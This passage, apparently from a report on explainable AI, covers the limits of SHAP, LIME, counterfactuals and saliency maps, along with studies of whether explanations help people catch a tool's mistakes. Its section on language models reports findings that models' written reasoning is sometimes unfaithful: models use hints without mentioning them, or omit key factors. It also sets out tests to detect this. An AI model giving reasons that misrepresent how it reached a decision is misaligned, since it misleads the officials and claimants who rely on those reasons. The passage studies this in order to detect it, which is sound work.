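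An officer could easily misread the result. Suppose the department flags scores above 35, and the officer discovers that the shared address is a hostel. Subtracting B's 20 points from the score of 60 leaves 40, so the flag still seems justified. But the model gives a claim with a new account and no shared address only 30, below the threshold. The two features together add 20 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the Shapley method splits that extra amount equally between them, so the officer can't see it from "A: 30, B: 20".

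The credit each feature gets also depends on what the program substitutes for a feature it treats as absent, since a model usually needs a value for every input. Sarpong and Commey list several options, including zero, the population average and values from other cases. If the program compares this claimant with people who all have new bank accounts and no shared address, A gets no credit and B gets 30. B now looks like the whole explanation, although neither the claim nor the model has changed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions like this choice of comparison, and that anyone who reports the numbers should report the assumptions with them.

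Even when the screen shows all the assumptions, the officer does not know whether the score is correct. The credits add up to 50 even if the claimant is honest. Nor does the officer know whether changing A would change anything outside the model. A claimant who kept an old bank account would score 20 instead of 60 but would be no more or less honest. Similarly, a hospital's model might give a patient a high risk of sepsis partly because a doctor had ordered a blood test. Cancelling the test would lower the score but leave the patient just as ill. Sarpong and Commey say that attributions reveal causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that the data even more rarely meet.

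### Imitating the model near one case

To build its small imitation of an opaque model, LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs them through the model, and looks for a simple formula that gives similar results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The user gets a short list of weights. The list answers the question of which simple rule behaves most like the model for cases like this one. In symbols, LIME looks for

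ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case, f is the opaque model and g is a candidate from the set G of simple models. L measures how badly g approximates f near x, π_x defines what counts as near, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is. LIME selects the candidate with the lowest sum of L and Ω(g), so it can select a somewhat worse approximation if that makes the explanation simpler. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) uses "fidelity" to mean how well an explanation approximates the model's predictions.

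In another version of their law-school example, Babic and Cohen replace the simple sum with a neural network. On a graph of test scores against grades, the network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, and the explanation is a straight line that nearly touches it. The line and the curve almost coincide for test scores around 165. At 175, the line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

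LIME would fit a new line for an applicant who already had 175, so someone who has 165 now could go wrong by using today's line to plan for next year. The more an applicant needs to improve, the further they have to move from the area where the explanation holds.

### Finding what would have changed the result

A program finds a counterfactual explanation, like the one about April's bribe, by searching for a small change to a case's inputs that would have produced a different result. The user gets a statement such as "the model would not have flagged this claim if the bank account had been older". In the example with a threshold of 35, that statement is true, because the score would have been 20. The model also would not have flagged the claim if nobody else had shared the address, because the score would have been 30. An officer who sees only the statement about the bank account may never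 ask about the hostel.

Counterfactuals are useful because anyone with access to the model can check them by running the case again. *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms* (Pégny, 2020) discusses the similar idea that officials in the French administration may be able to explain many outputs by reasoning about inputs and results, without going into how the algorithm works.

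*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and some similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a fairly complex model behaves, for example to find out what an applicant should change. Testing the model directly, by running it repeatedly, can work better once someone has a precise question. The officer with the hostel has one, so a button that reruns the claim with a corrected address would be more useful than a list of credits.

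### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a coloured overlay. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?* describes Grad-CAM, a popular method for producing one. Grad-CAM uses signals from one of the network's last layers to calculate which regions of an image contributed most to a possible diagnosis. The overlay highlights those regions but does not identify what the network responded to within them. For example, a bright patch on a chest X-ray does not show whether the network responded to a shadow on the lung, a rib or a drainage tube.

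*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings for 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The map's brightest point lay inside the marked area in 57.5% of cases for one network and 38.1% for another. When radiologists marked the most representative point themselves, it fell inside the area in 88.8% of cases. Results depended heavily on the condition, and the first network's maps were right 96.4% of the time for enlarged hearts at another hospital. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, heat maps scored 91% on a similar pointing test with CT scans.

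A location test doesn't show whether a miss means that the map misrepresents the network or that the network relied on something outside the marked area, such as the drainage tube. In the second case, the map is accurate and the doctor has learned something important.

Scrambling what a network has learned helps researchers check whether a saliency map reflects that learning. If the map hardly changes, it was not showing what the network had learned. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied this test to eight methods, and also tested whether the maps found abnormalities and whether they were repeatable and reproducible. Every method failed at least one test. The study recommends that anyone who wants to locate an abnormality use a model built for that purpose.

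### Do explanations match the model?

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how closely LIME's simple formulas followed an opaque model. For the median case, the formula reproduced about 55% of the variation in the model's outputs near that case. For a fifth of cases, it reproduced less than half. An officer who saw such an explanation would get a list of factors without being told how much it left out.

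Fidelity can be much better or much worse than this. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that standard LIME scored 0.297 for fidelity on a set of Californian housing data, while a version that used a small tree instead of a weighted sum scored 0.960. Standard LIME was also extremely stable in that study, meaning that repeated runs gave nearly the same explanation. It can therefore repeat a poor explanation and falsely reassure an officer who runs it twice to check.

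The same method can also be more accurate on one dataset than on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a faithfulness score on which random explanations get about 0 and perfect ones would get 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on California housing data, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine-quality data. A department therefore cannot rely on a method's accuracy on other data to show that it is accurate for its own fraud model.

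SHAP's credits add up exactly, or very nearly, to the score they explain, which can make them look more trustworthy than they are. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* found the sums correct to about 15 decimal places in all 3,240 explanations, but notes that the method guarantees this, so it is no evidence that the explanations are stable. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found that when inputs changed slightly, SHAP's explanations generally shifted more than LIME's. Such shifts could give two claimants with almost identical files noticeably different explanations.

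Different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and interviewed people who use them at work, 84% of whom had run into such conflicts. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median correlation between two methods' rankings of the same inputs was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods are designed to answer different questions. But the interviews revealed no principled way of choosing between them, and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports that data scientists tend to choose a method partly because it fits their intuition. A department that chooses this way will get explanations that confirm what it already believes about fraud.

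### "Insincere-by-design"

Babic and Cohen call explanations from programs such as LIME and SHAP "insincere-by-design" because these programs give a plausible account of a decision that may not be the true one.

They compare explanation methods to a court clerk whom a prisoner asks why a judge refused parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a school diploma in prison, and says the prisoner was refused for lacking one. The pattern is real, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas. Perhaps everyone who got parole was also wearing a blue T-shirt. The prisoner may now spend a year earning a diploma that doesn't affect the judge's decision.

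LIME and SHAP have one advantage over the clerk, who can only look for patterns in the judge's past decisions. The programs can change an input and run the model again. If a model doesn't use T-shirt colour, changing the colour will not change its score, and a carefully run test will show this.

Babic and Cohen also object that the explanations contradict one another. In their law school example, applying the straight line that explains one applicant's rejection would have admitted another applicant whom the network also rejected. If the two applicants compared explanations, they would conclude that the school had misled at least one of them. But a complex model can give the same input more weight for one applicant than for another, so both explanations may be accurate for the person who received them. The school misleads people when it presents either line as its admission rule. It could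 defensibly tell an applicant, "For scores close to yours, a better test result would have helped most," if somebody had checked that claim.

A different reply comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that people need a legitimate reason for a decision and that it does not have to be the one that produced it. A bank could point to an applicant's low income even if it didn't know what had moved the score. Babic and Cohen answer with a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, a reason the judge never uses against white defendants. Each sentence comes with an acceptable reason, and the pattern is still racist. We put up with judges who cannot report their true motives because people often don't know them. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing an interpretable model. (In their 2026 article with Savulescu, Babic and Cohen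 moved closer to Hadfield's view.)

The distinction matters in American credit law because, as O'Shaughnessy explains, a lender who refuses credit must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that explanations from approximate models might not meet this requirement.

### Can anyone check an explanation?

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, doubts that anyone can tell how good explanation methods are. If someone tells you that a German phrase means "have a nice day", you cannot judge the translation unless you know some German. People use machine learning to find patterns that they cannot put into words. An explanation translates such a pattern into familiar terms, but nobody understands the original pattern well enough to check the translation.

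Explanations are also difficult to score. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* found that one method, which removes inputs to see how the output changes, often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 for faithfulness. The faithfulness test worked in much the same way as the method, so the high scores may partly reflect that similarity.

Still, people can test a translation without knowing the language. If a phrase is supposed to mean "the station is on the left", they can turn left and look for the station. Similarly, if an explanation implies that a shared address led to a flag, an officer can change the address and see whether the flag disappears. This tests only the explanation's prediction about that change, but that is all the officer needs in the hostel case.

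Explanations help much less with detecting discrimination, the case that worries Robbins. A model might use a stand-in for race that nobody would recognise, and no list of familiar inputs would reveal it. Comparing results across racial groups, as Krishnan suggests, would be more useful. Robbins thinks explanations are more useful in research, where a wrong suggestion wastes only some of scientists' time, but would still keep opaque models out of decisions that people need to understand.

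### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a department would lose by following that advice. Babic and Cohen report an argument by Dziugaite and colleagues that a developer who considers only interpretable models is choosing from a smaller set, and the best model in that set may be less accurate than the best model overall. In Babic and Cohen's law-school example, the simple formula makes 9 mistakes about 150 applicants and the neural network makes 6.

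Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. When many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be interpretable. For example, a three-rule model predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, as accurately as the commercial tool COMPAS. A trade-off can still exist in principle but be absent in many real cases.

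*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared opaque and interpretable models on public-policy data. The models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese school students would fail and which of 21,613 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. In both tasks, the best opaque model was right 89% of the time and the best interpretable one 88%.

The choice of measure changed the result for houses. Bell and colleagues assumed that tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they measured how many of the houses in each model's top-ranked quarter were actually expensive. The best opaque model scored 85% and the best interpretable one 78%, so assessors using the opaque model would find 70 more expensive houses per 1,000 inspections. For students, the two kinds of model tied at 77% on this measure.

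Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood interpretable models better than opaque ones. For each task, they recruited 168 people who worked in education or property and asked them to predict a model's output for one case and name its most important input. On average, people did no better with interpretable models, and they found them more confusing. Many people who saw a decision tree assumed that the top input was the most important, which was not always true. But the participants spent only about ten minutes on the survey and never had to trace a mistake, so the study did not test the way the officer uses an interpretable model when taking 3 points off for the hostel.

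Later comparisons mostly find that explainable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones but sometimes much less so. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of nearly 100 datasets in which a more explainable model was just as accurate for almost 70% of them. *XNNTab* (2025) reports gaps that vary widely by dataset. A decision tree scored 0.787 on one dataset, where XGBoost, a popular opaque method, scored 0.815, and 0.448 on another, where XGBoost scored 0.638. XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be interpretable, nearly matched XGBoost on the second dataset with 0.634, but trailed it on a third, 0.878 to 0.942.

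*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. It included no opaque models, so it did not measure the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. For yes-or-no classification, such as deciding whether to flag a claim, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which method would perform best. A department that tries one simple model and finds it inaccurate has therefore learned little about interpretable models in general. It should try several and compare them with the opaque model on the measure that matters for its decisions.

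All these comparisons used tables, where each column means something to a person. Images are harder, because a model may take in millions of pixels and no single pixel means anything. Babic and Cohen propose that developers start with an interpretable model and switch only if there is evidence that an opaque one would be more suitable, but they do not want the law to require interpretable models everywhere. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would give up some accuracy so that people can see the factors the model actually uses.

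### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can read a claimant's whole file, recommend a decision and give its reasons in ordinary sentences, as a person would. An officer could copy these reasons straight into a letter. But the model generates them as text, just as it generates the recommendation, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached that recommendation. Researchers call reasons that do so "faithful". Most tests of faithfulness examine the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

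*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two influential sets of tests. Turpin and colleagues added a bias to their questions, for example by suggesting a wrong answer, and found that this could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using the reasoning to reach it.

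Work from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether models' written reasoning is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews findings that models still often use a hint without mentioning it, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to get the answer right. In other cases the reasoning is "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than similar models without that training, although the test used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. It also describes models that appear faithful but leave out key factors.

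These findings suggest that an officer should have more confidence in some of a model's stated reasons than in others. If the model adds up a claimant's income from six payslips, it probably needs the steps it writes down, and the officer can check the sums in any case. If it judges that a claimant's story "seems inconsistent", it may not have needed written steps, and the reasons it gives may have had little to do with the judgment.

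*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that a department could adapt. A tester changes the factors that the model's explanation presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Suppose a model recommends suspending a payment and gives a missing payslip as the reason. If it makes the same recommendation after somebody adds the payslip, the missing payslip was not the deciding factor. The department should repeat each test several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

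Finding a factor that the model left out of its written reasons is harder, because those reasons don't show which detail to change. The department can start by changing details that should make no difference, such as the claimant's name or nationality. If changing the name changes the recommendation but the stated reason is still the missing payslip, the officer should not put that reason in the letter.

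## Do explanations help people notice a tool's mistakes?

Deployers often leave the final decision to a person because they expect that person to catch the tool's mistakes. But the person can add more mistakes than they correct, as the doctor who overruled a more accurate tool did.

### When does review improve accuracy?

Suppose a decision has two possible answers, such as "fraud" and "no fraud", and a tool gives the right one with probability a. The user overrides a share h of the tool's wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. With only two answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always creates a mistake. The accuracy of the final decisions is therefore

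a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The first term counts the right outputs that the user leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones that the user corrects. Review beats the tool when this sum is greater than a, which happens when (1 − a)h > af, or

h / f > a / (1 − a)

If a tool is right 90% of the time, a / (1 − a) is 9, so overrides raise accuracy only if the user is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 of this tool's outputs, corrects half of the 100 mistakes and overrides a tenth of the 900 right answers. The officer is five times as likely to override a mistake as a right answer, but the review gains 50 right decisions and loses 90, so 860 are right instead of 900.

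The required ratio also depends on which outputs the officer reviews. In Department A, only about one flag in twelve was correct, so an officer who decided by coin toss would be right more often than the flags were. In Department B, 69% of flags were correct, which makes the required ratio 2.25. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed fraud, the ratio falls to about 0.56, because catching one false flag makes up for wrongly rejecting four true ones. Reviewing flags that could cut off someone's income can therefore be worthwhile even if reviewing everything would make the tool less accurate.

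A user with perfectly appropriate reliance would have an h of 100% and an f of zero. Automation bias lowers h, and too much distrust raises f. A low h doesn't prove automation bias, though, because the user may have had no evidence that the outputs were wrong. Someone who accepts every output has an h and an f of zero and does exactly as well as the tool, so their review takes time without changing any decisions.

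Suppose the user ignores the tool and is right with probability p, whether or not the tool is right. Then h is p and f is 1 − p, and the user is more accurate than the tool only if p is greater than a. A less accurate user can still improve the decisions, but needs some way of telling which outputs to doubt, which explanations are supposed to provide.

### More accurate decisions, more missed mistakes

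*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes overseeing a tool as a signal detection task, a type of problem in psychology where people try to pick out a signal from background noise. Here the signal is evidence that an output is wrong. People differ in how well they can distinguish this evidence from noise and in how much of it they want before they act. An explanation could help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, or it could just make them more willing to accept both.

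The table shows how different these effects are, using invented figures for 1,000 outputs from the 90% accurate tool.

| Officer | Mistakes corrected | Right outputs overridden | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every output | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |
| Has no explanations | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 860 |
| Has persuasive explanations | 30 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 894 |
| Has explanations that expose mistakes | 70 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 934 |

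Persuasive explanations raise the officer's accuracy from 86% to 89.4%, but the officer lets 70 of the tool's mistakes through instead of 50. An experiment that measured only overall accuracy would show that the explanations helped on average, but not that they harmed the 20 people whose cases the officer would otherwise have corrected.

Explanations can make people more accurate by leading them to accept more good advice or to reject more bad advice. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if they show people some wrong outputs and report the results for those separately, and many don't. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made people more accurate, but every piece of advice in the experiment was correct, so it could not show whether explanations also lead people to reject more bad advice.

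### Experiments that included wrong outputs

Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in almost every case the tool would have done better alone. In one study, people guessing a stranger's income category were right 65% of the time by themselves and 73% with the tool and its explanations. The tool alone was right 75% of the time, so participants could have done better by accepting all its suggestions.

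Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the tool were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, some did the same for 50 book reviews, and others answered 20 practice logic questions for the American law school admission test. The tool was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument for the logic questions.

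On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone, 89% when they saw the tool's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that led to its answer. In all three tasks, people with the tool did better than either people or the tool alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results.

For beer reviews and logic questions, the overall figures combined two opposite effects, because explanations of the tool's answer made people more accurate when the tool was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The logic questions show how this can happen. One of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each wrong answer in the same tone as the arguments for the right ones, so participants could learn little from a sensible argument about whether the answer was correct.

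For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the tool was wrong. The tool mostly made mistakes on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who saw these mistakes learned to rely on it less.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, using models that the researchers had deliberately biased (*JAMA*, 2023, described in Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The clinicians read about real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which part of the chest X-ray the model had used.

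| What the clinicians saw | Change from 73% accuracy without a model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did about two points better than those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The true effect could have been anything from a loss of about three points to a gain of about seven, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But it does show that heat maps fell far short of undoing the harm the biased models caused.

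Some of these heat maps clearly showed the model's flaw by highlighting low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A highlighted bone is useful only to someone who then asks why bones would affect a pneumonia prediction. Herbert was in a similar position with the list of inputs that included April's college and postcode.

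The evidence on heat maps that come with ordinary models isn't much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and practice may have contributed to it because the conditions came one after another. The review rated this study as one of eight, about 16% of the total, with a low risk of bias. In another of the eight, 118 people who were not experts preferred counterfactual explanations to two other kinds, and reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction. These responses don't show that they would notice more mistakes, and extra trust in a wrong output would make them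 notice fewer.

Gaube and colleagues cite a similar result from outside medicine. Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong advice in a personnel selection task.

### When a language model explains its diagnosis

A more hopeful result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. A case consisted of a short description of a patient and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologist typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without a language model. The other groups saw advice from GPT-4, an early model by the standards of 2026, in one of three formats:

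- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a brief justification for each
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without the model. Their advantage was 7.2 points over those who saw a single diagnosis and 9.7 points over those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

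The reported figures on how often radiologists overrode the model support only part of this conclusion. They are given below as ranges because the rates varied with whether the explanation itself was right.

| Format | Wrong diagnoses overridden | Right diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| List of five | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 70% | 6–9% |

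The list of five diagnoses clearly made radiologists worse at rejecting a wrong diagnosis, counting a list as wrong when its first item was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so doctors stop thinking about others. Step-by-step reasoning did not lead radiologists to reject more wrong diagnoses than a bare answer did. Its advantage over the bare answer came partly from radiologists rejecting fewer correct diagnoses.

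GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned in steps, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. They found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning when they included only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, but this comparison leaves out many of the cases in which the format could matter. The radiologists also don't seem to have checked each step closely, since they accepted a right diagnosis 94% of the time when its explanation was faulty and 91% when the explanation was sound.

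The override formula has to change slightly here, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis can replace it with another wrong one. It should use the share of wrong outputs that the doctor replaces with the right answer. The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Radiologists in the step-by-step group overrode at most 9.2% of its right diagnoses, so they lost no more than about 7 correct answers per 100 cases. They would have beaten the model if they had found the right answer in more than 37% of the cases it got wrong. They did not, so they corrected at most 37% of its mistakes, although they rejected 70% of them.

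Noticing a mistake is still useful when a radiologist can order another test or ask a colleague instead of guessing again, as they could on a ward. A study that scores only the first written answer cannot measure that benefit.

### Who is better alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, it used Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, nor did showing the AI's confidence.

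The effect of combining people with the AI depended strongly on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

In two of the tasks in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, the AI was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. To do better than a 73% accurate tool alone, a reviewer needs an h/f ratio above 2.7. If the hotel group corrected 40% of the AI's mistakes, for example, they must have overridden about 20% of its right answers, which is a ratio of 2. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging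 when to trust themselves.

This fits the exception in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where explanations helped with mistakes that most people could have spotted anyway. It is also a problem for deployers, who usually buy a tool because it is better than their staff. Staff are least likely to improve on a tool's decisions when the tool is better than they are.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for new studies, extract the numbers and update the results. The version of 26 October 2026 covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the much smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone.

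In the new data, unlike the earlier data, people gained more from AI that explained its output than from AI that did not. Language models may give better explanations than heat maps and highlighted words do. But the gain is measured against people working alone, so explanations that simply persuaded people to follow the AI would also produce it, as long as the AI was usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, because papers that included explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They do not report that explanations helped people outperform the AI.

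### Judges who see a risk score

Courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to study real decisions. These studies show how experienced officials treat a tool's advice when a person's liberty depends on it, but they don't compare scores with and without explanations.

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In an experiment there, the judge saw the scores and recommendation only for randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first randomised trial in real courts of how such scores affect judges.

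A judge's mistakes are hard to count in such a trial, because nobody learns how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the difference in mistakes between cases with and without a score. Scores were assigned to cases at random, so the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people in each group, the judge released 620 such people when shown the scores and 600 when not. The judge must then have imposed unnecessary bail on 20 fewer people with the scores, even though nobody knows the total in either group.

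Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to interim data from 1,891 cases. Without seeing the tool's recommendation, the judge disagreed with it in 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement to about 25%, but the judge's error rate did not change significantly. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who did not need it. So the judge seems to have been right to overrule it fairly often, though perhaps not always in the right cases.

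The PSA is simple enough for a judge to follow. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that it uses nine factors with whole-number weights, much like the benefits department's list of points. This simplicity was evidently not enough to make the tool useful. They also explain how a judge might improve on the tool's prediction or make it worse. The judge sees things that the tool's data leave out, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and some of these are informative, which raises h. But tiredness and irrelevant features of the defendant's manner can also affect the judge, and this noise raises f.

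Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s to encourage judges to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore did influence judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to prison received one, judges used the scores less over time, and there was no reliable evidence that reoffending fell.

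Part of the reason is that judges had aims besides accurate prediction. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. If judges had followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants, but it rose by only 4. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also interpret the judges' systematic departures from the tool as a sign that they had other aims.

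Under the override formula, a judge who spares a high-risk nineteen-year-old prison is wrong if the defendant reoffends. But the judge may have accepted the prediction and still thought prison undeserved. Before treating overrides as mistakes, a deployer has to check that users are judging the same thing the tool predicts. This doesn't justify every override. In the courts that responded most to the scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

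Judges may also rely on a score to protect themselves from blame. Several told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders so that judges could give longer sentences to those at high risk, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. One possible reason is that a low score protected judges from political criticism for being lenient. If so, the score changed decisions by shifting blame away from judges, whether or not it gave them new information.

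Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the wider literature concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. It also finds little evidence about when judges' overrides improve decisions.

### Designs that could raise the number of mistakes caught

An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake if the user can check it against something outside the tool. An officer who reads "This address appears on four other claims" can check the address against a list of hostels, but has nothing to look up after reading "This claim resembles earlier frauds." The arguments in the logic task were hard to use for a similar reason, because testing one meant solving the problem again. No experiment described above varied only how easy an explanation was to check, so this reading of the results is plausible but still needs a direct test.

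Some mistakes are in a tool's rule and affect many cases at once, so an explanation of the whole system may be better at exposing them. Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an Austrian tool to 30 people through text, conversation or an interactive display in *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. The tool was meant to sort job-seekers by their chances of finding work, with an employee confirming or correcting each result. It rated women's chances lower, and those of people of some nationalities. After the explanation, participants could discuss whether the tool was fair, though how well they did so depended on how well they had understood it. The researchers did not test whether the explanations would help an employee catch more wrong classifications.

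Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance by varying the explanation according to the tool's confidence. The screen always showed the case for the tool's answer, and when confidence was low it also showed the case for the alternative. People agreed less often with the low-confidence answers, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants who became suspicious still had to work out the right answer, and they had little help with mistakes that the tool made with high confidence.

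Giving the person and the tool different parts of the job may work better. Only 3 of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis did this, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better performance relative to both people alone and the better of the person and the tool. In the benefits department, software might compare payslips with declared income while the officer talks to the claimant about anything unusual. The officer would then spend time on evidence the software doesn't have instead of rechecking the same file.

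In another design, users record their own judgment before they see the tool's. This stops the tool's answer from influencing their first impression and gives the deployer a record of what users would have decided alone. But people may then stick to their first answer. If an officer is right 70% of the time and the tool 90%, an officer who always does so will still be right only 70% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Recording a judgment first therefore makes most sense where users are at least as good as the tool, or where a disagreement leads to a further check, such as a phone call or a second reader.

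Using explanations to catch mistakes takes time. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment had no time limit on each case, but Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. An officer with a quota may stop reading an explanation after finding a reason to approve.

The user's expertise in the specific task also matters. Gaube and colleagues cite an experiment published in 2023 in which doctors who were not experts in reading X-rays benefited from correct advice with explanations. Such doctors have the most to learn from good advice, but they are probably also the least able to recognise when advice is wrong.

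### What a deployer should expect of human oversight

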